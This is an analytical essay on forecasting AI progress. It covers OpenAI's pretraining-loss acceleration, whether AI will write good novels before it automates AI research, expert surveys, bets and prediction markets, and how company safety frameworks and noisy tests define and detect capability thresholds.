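In November, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 (2022). OpenAI had tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

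Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text. The first rate therefore raises the typical p by about 2% a year, and the second by about 17%. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

This doesn't mean that AI capabilities are growing seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

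The capability indices show no corresponding break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The shape of the record could be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little test material and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, and so many successive improvements would be unlikely to happen by chance. But the later fall looks steeper because it follows a flat stretch, with little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

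That flat stretch also suggests a cause other than AI labour. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter called gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used computing power it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. On this account, research done mostly by humans and chips that had been sitting unused produced the bend, and gw thinks any other explanation has to improve on this one.

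The timing supports this explanation for the start of the fall. In March, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than a quarter of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and a model that appears in March depends on work done months earlier. AI probably contributed more to the later models, since OpenAI's researchers credit its coding agent with helping to produce key ideas about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss record does not separate the contributions of AI, staff and computing power, so no percentage like METR's 80% is available for OpenAI. The record does count against Chollet's expectation of roughly steady progress, because pretraining barely improved for years and then improved quickly.

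### Whether the view applies to art

The claim that general ability achieves little without other inputs applies less strongly to art. A model needs very little time or compute to write a draft, and it has already been trained on most of the books a novelist would learn from. Chollet's point about surroundings still holds to some extent, because a novelist also draws on places and people that no book describes. But a lack of experiments is unlikely to keep a capable AI from writing a good novel.

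The scarce input in art is readers' time. Suppose an author spends 12 months on a novel and then waits three months for test readers. If an AI writes the book in an hour, the process still takes three months instead of 15, so it is five times faster, as in the research example. An AI with good taste could skip the test readers, just as a researcher with good judgement can skip some experiments.

Readers also limit how much good the finished books can do. Someone who reads 12 novels a year won't read a 13th just because another million have come out, so they benefit only if the 12 get better. This is one reason the many AI-assisted books on Amazon had brought readers only a small gain by 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between inventing something and changing how people live applies here too, although a reader can try a new author far more easily than a factory can change its machines.

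An AI developer whose experiments are queuing can buy more chips, but a publisher can get more hours of reading only by drawing people away from something else. This shortage of readers does little to delay the milestone of autonomous creative output, because that requires only some works that people find worth having, and a single novel needs few readers to qualify. Similarly, a shortage of chips might leave AI able to do all the research but only a few times faster than people did it.

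## Why the two thresholds are hard to place and to separate

Even if art and AI research draw on the same general ability, AI may become good enough at one well before the other, because one may be harder. Forecasters can measure roughly how fast AI is improving, but they know much less about how hard it is for a machine to write a worthwhile novel or run a research programme.

### A simple model of the gap

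Suppose an AI's ability and a task's difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the AI can do a task once its ability reaches that difficulty. If ability rises by r points a year, a task that is d points harder than another will become possible d/r years later. For example, if running a research programme is 6 points harder than writing a novel, and ability rises by 12 points a year, AI will be able to write a novel six months before it can run a research programme. If ability rises twice as fast, the gap will be three months.

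Progress in Anthropic's models has recently sped up by about that much. The yearly gain on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). A 6-point gain used to take about five months and now takes about two and a half. When progress is this fast, good novels and automated AI research could arrive close together even if they require few of the same skills.

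Nobody knows the two difficulties to within a few points. Suppose each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in their difference then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The estimated difference is 6 points, so the expected order is wrong if that estimate is more than 6 points, or 0.42 standard deviations, too high. If the errors are normally distributed, that happens about 34% of the time.

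Faster progress doesn't make the order easier to predict. It reduces the time between the two thresholds and the uncertainty about that time by the same proportion, so the chance of getting the order wrong stays at 34%. A forecaster could be 95% sure of the order only if the tasks were about 23 points apart, which is nearly two years of progress at 12 points a year.

Models are also better in some fields than in others. Suppose training on checkable tasks makes a model 10 points better at research than its general ability would suggest, and no better at fiction. Research is then 4 points easier for it than the novel, and comes four months earlier. If the 10 points went to fiction instead, research would come 16 months after the novel.

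AI may also improve at different rates in the two fields. Suppose it is now 12 points short of writing a good novel and 18 points short of running a research programme. If both abilities rise by 12 points a year, AI can write the novel in a year and run the programme six months later. But if developers concentrate on code and fiction ability rises by only 3 points a year, research still takes 18 months while the novel takes four years. If research ability alone then improved twice as fast, the gap would widen from two and a half years to more than three.

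### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) is the best record of what AI researchers used to believe about these milestones. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues were surveyed about when various tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each of the 39 tasks received about 250 estimates, which the researchers combined into a single forecast.

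The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance. The paper shows most of these dates only in plots, so some entries are ranges.

| Milestone | Wording in the survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hit song | "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", as a complete audio file | Slightly before the bestseller |
| Bestseller | A novel or short story that could "make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | About 2030 |
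| Machine-learning paper | From a one-sentence research question, run a study and produce a paper that "could be accepted at a leading machine learning conference", with no further human help | Between 2033 and 2047 |
| Famous mathematics problem | Given a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "solve one without more input from humans" | About 2050 |
| AI researcher, as an occupation | Unaided machines can do the job "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Between 2047 and 2116 |

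Researchers expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could regularly produce publishable theorems or solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. They would have considered a good AI novel a very early and unreliable sign of automated AI research.

These dates have changed from survey to survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2034 for the bestseller in a 2019 survey. The Decoder puts it at about 2038 in the 2022 survey and 2030 in the 2023 one. AI Impacts, which ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that the date for fully automating the job of AI researcher moved a quarter of a century closer between the two. Among respondents who named dates for fixed probabilities, the date for the bestseller moved about six years earlier, but the date for publishable mathematics hardly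 changed. Respondents had just seen ChatGPT write fluent prose, and seem to have revised their views of writing much more than their views of mathematics.

### How events compared

AI reached the mathematics milestone more than 20 years early and has probably met the survey's wording in full. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't strictly meet it, because the question allows no further human input and Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months. But the question's list is not limited to Millennium Prize problems, and most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

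Even researchers asked much closer to the event did not expect it so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

It is harder to say whether AI has reached the bestseller milestone, because there is no mention of human help in the question. Novels containing AI text have sold tens of thousands of copies, and someone who reads the question loosely might count them, although the evidence doesn't show that any made the New York Times list. They would not count if the AI had to work alone, since a person may have planned the plot and written most of the words. The song milestone has the same problem, because someone could have listened to a thousand songs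 and picked the best one.

The machine-learning paper is in doubt because its wording rules out human help, and systems that work alone still show poor judgement. Sayash Kapoor's team tested one that did the engineering well but reached conclusions too narrow to mean much. A paper with such conclusions would probably not get into a leading conference.

AI reached the bestseller and the mathematics problem at about the same time on a loose reading, and the mathematics problem first on a strict one. The novel didn't have a 20-year lead on either reading. A likely reason is that proofs can be checked, so developers could train models on them far more effectively than on stories. In the model above, this is a large bonus for mathematics that respondents hadn't expected.

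The experts' sense of order had some value. Someone who checked the 2016 version of the survey against events compared its forecasts with the same dates shuffled at random among the milestones, and became slightly more confident that experts can tell which areas will advance fastest. But experts can be roughly right about dozens of tasks, including folding laundry and playing Go, and still be badly wrong about a particular pair.

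### How wording changes the dates

In the 2023 survey, forecasts for full automation differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. One group of respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

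Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or close to it. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, but the two questions differed in two ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after several about specific jobs, including one that asked respondents to think of a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon or a judge may make full automation seem further away than thinking about tasks does.

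The date for AI researchers is probably subject to the same effect, because it came from the questions about occupations. It falls after 2047, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task, including everything AI researchers do. The survey asked about writing a bestseller as a task and about AI research as a job, so its dates for the two are poor evidence about the gap between them.

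A smaller change, to the format of the question, also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success. The others gave the chance of success by particular years. For machines doing every task, the first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. If changing the format can move the answer by 17 years, a survey can't show which of two milestones will come first when they are only a year or two apart.

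### A bet on books and discoveries

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, puts literary and scientific milestones in the same list. Marcus is the critic who doubted that AI could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, and Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. Taken at face value, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

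Three of the tasks are far harder than the milestones discussed so far. AI must write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with "little or no human involvement". The other seven include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify.

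Both men agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and their rules don't allow ten completely separate systems. But the bet can't settle whether an AI that can make worthwhile art can also do research. If AI does the seven easier tasks, Brundage needs only one of the other three. He could win if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery but wrote no good books, or if it wrote a great novel but made no discovery.

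The rules on human help are also open to interpretation. The judges are to ask whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Using those weeks to set up a writing system would fit the idea of little human involvement, but using them to edit its novel would not. The judges would have to decide where setup ends and editing begins.

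### A market on films

The blogger Scott Alexander asked a narrower question on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade on future events and the price serves as a forecast. *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full...* is about whether AI will be able to make a film from a prompt, such as a request for a two-hour crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, although it only has to be "pretty good". In April 2026 the market price implied a 26% chance of this.

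Traders disagreed about what counts as making a film from a prompt. One asked whether it would count if a coding agent wrote the script, generated the shots and edited them together. Another thought it would, however many AI models the system combined, provided that each film needed no extra human work. Under that trader's proposed test, a person should be able to make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. This is a good test of autonomy, because a system fails if someone has to watch and repair each film, but it doesn't specify how many of the thousand films must be good.

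An automated trader in the market put the chance at only 12–15%. It argued that a film needs a coherent story, acting and direction over two hours, while the video models of the time made clips of up to a minute. It also cited OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to shut down Sora, its video app. Other traders guessed that Sora had cost too much to run or that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on its main business. If they were right, films could arrive late because companies preferred to use their computing power elsewhere, and the delay would be weak evidence of how hard films are to make.

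### Forecasts for 2027

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

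Their forecasts have moved quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, an earlier milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. At that time Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

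METR's investigation at Anthropic did the most to change Lifland and colleagues' minds. They calculate from it that AI progress there is 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They then estimated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
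| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |

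These dates span more than a year, even though they come from the same group and describe the same milestone. That is longer than the six-month gap in the simple model, so a forecaster who used one method for research and another for novels could conclude that either one comes first.

The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would presumably write excellent novels, so on this view the two milestones could easily arrive within a year of each other. But METR's estimate of faster progress covers well-specified tasks, as Bot Mutiny notes, and writing a novel is not well specified. The forecast for fiction depends on automated researchers improving AI's writing as quickly as its mathematics, despite the shortage of readers to judge the writing.

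Todd's scoring of past forecasts gives some reason to take early dates seriously. Looking back over 18 months, Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

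The largest forecasting errors Todd describes were in mathematics and programming. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says part of the mistake was treating equal percentage-point gains as equal progress, when going from 2% to 4% may be as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%. A model can therefore seem far below a threshold shortly before crossing it.

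However, a forecaster who expected progress in mathematics too late should not necessarily expect novels sooner, because mathematics turned out to be unusually easy to train on. Todd also reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes 13 to 17 months, which is impressively close for dates but not close enough to predict which of two milestones will come first.

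### How companies define a threshold for AI research

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would require stronger precautions, and some of these frameworks include the ability to speed up AI research. According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for this threshold. The company observes or expects that its models are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the extra speed is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

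In a document for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The disagreement is understandable, because METR's central estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Counting only the part of the speed-up due to AI gives about 1.7.

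More data might not settle the question soon. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, but both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of the nonpublic evidence.

Anthropic's threshold also differs from automated AI research as defined here, because it depends on how fast the models improve, not on who does the work. The pace of progress could double while people still chose every research question, and AI could do all the research without doubling the pace if computing power were short.

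To deal with this, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* after a workshop with 20 experts. Under the first, a company has automated most of its research and engineering if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and engineers. AI agents cross the second if they could improve themselves or other systems enough to cause a catastrophe within about a year, with limited computing power and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross the second threshold, even if it automates most research.

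In OpenAI's survey of its staff, the median respondent would trade 40% of a team for the best agents. That falls just short of the 50% in Clymer and colleagues' definition but would meet a threshold of one third, which suggests how much the exact number matters. People are also guessing when they answer such questions, since nobody has tested the effect of dismissing half of a research team.

### Why tests near a threshold give unclear answers

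An AI rarely jumps straight from always failing a task to always succeeding. Suppose its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/5)), where a is its ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, it succeeds half the time. Its ability must exceed the difficulty by 11 points for it to succeed 90% of the time, and by 23 points for 99%. If its ability grows by 12 points a year, going from 50% to 90% takes 11 months, nearly twice the gap between the novel and the research programme in the original example.

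The order can therefore depend on how much reliability people demand. If research is 6 points harder, but people accept a 50% success rate for research and demand 90% for novels, AI reaches the research threshold five months before the novel threshold. If those standards are swapped, it reaches the novel threshold first, by 17 months. A publisher might reasonably accept a low success rate because a failed novel costs little to generate, while a company whose experiments cost thousands of dollars each might want a higher one.

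The result of a small test depends partly on luck. If the threshold is 50%, a system with a true success rate of 45% will pass a test of 20 tasks about 41% of the time, and one with a true rate of 55% will fail about a quarter of the time. Researchers can reduce this error by using more tasks, but tasks that resemble real research projects or whole novels are expensive to run and slow to grade.

Results also depend on how hard someone tries to get the best from a model. The 2023 survey allows a well-funded lab up to a year to make a task work, Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars and ten person-weeks, and the film trader's test allows 20 seconds. The same model could pass by the survey's standard and fail by the trader's. Instructions matter too, since some models did much better on creativity tests when researchers told them to be creative. If a model fails to write a good novel,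 the tester may just not have found the right instructions.

The number of successes also depends on whether the tester allows human help. In the six months to September, more than half of the successes that OpenAI's agents had on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human help. Help with fiction is harder to measure, because it may be a single remark that the ending doesn't work, and that remark might be the most valuable contribution to the book.

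The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. If the pass mark on Epoch's everyday work were 75%, Claude Fable 5.2 would pass and GPT-6.2 Astra would fail, although they score almost the same on standard benchmarks. Outside testers may also lack access to the best models, and Kinniment and colleagues at METR based their findings on publicly available ones. A company's stronger, unreleased model may cross a research threshold months before outsiders can test it. Readers could also be slow to notice the first worthwhile novel an AI wrote alone if it came out under a pen name among the hundreds of thousands of ebooks that Amazon releases every month.
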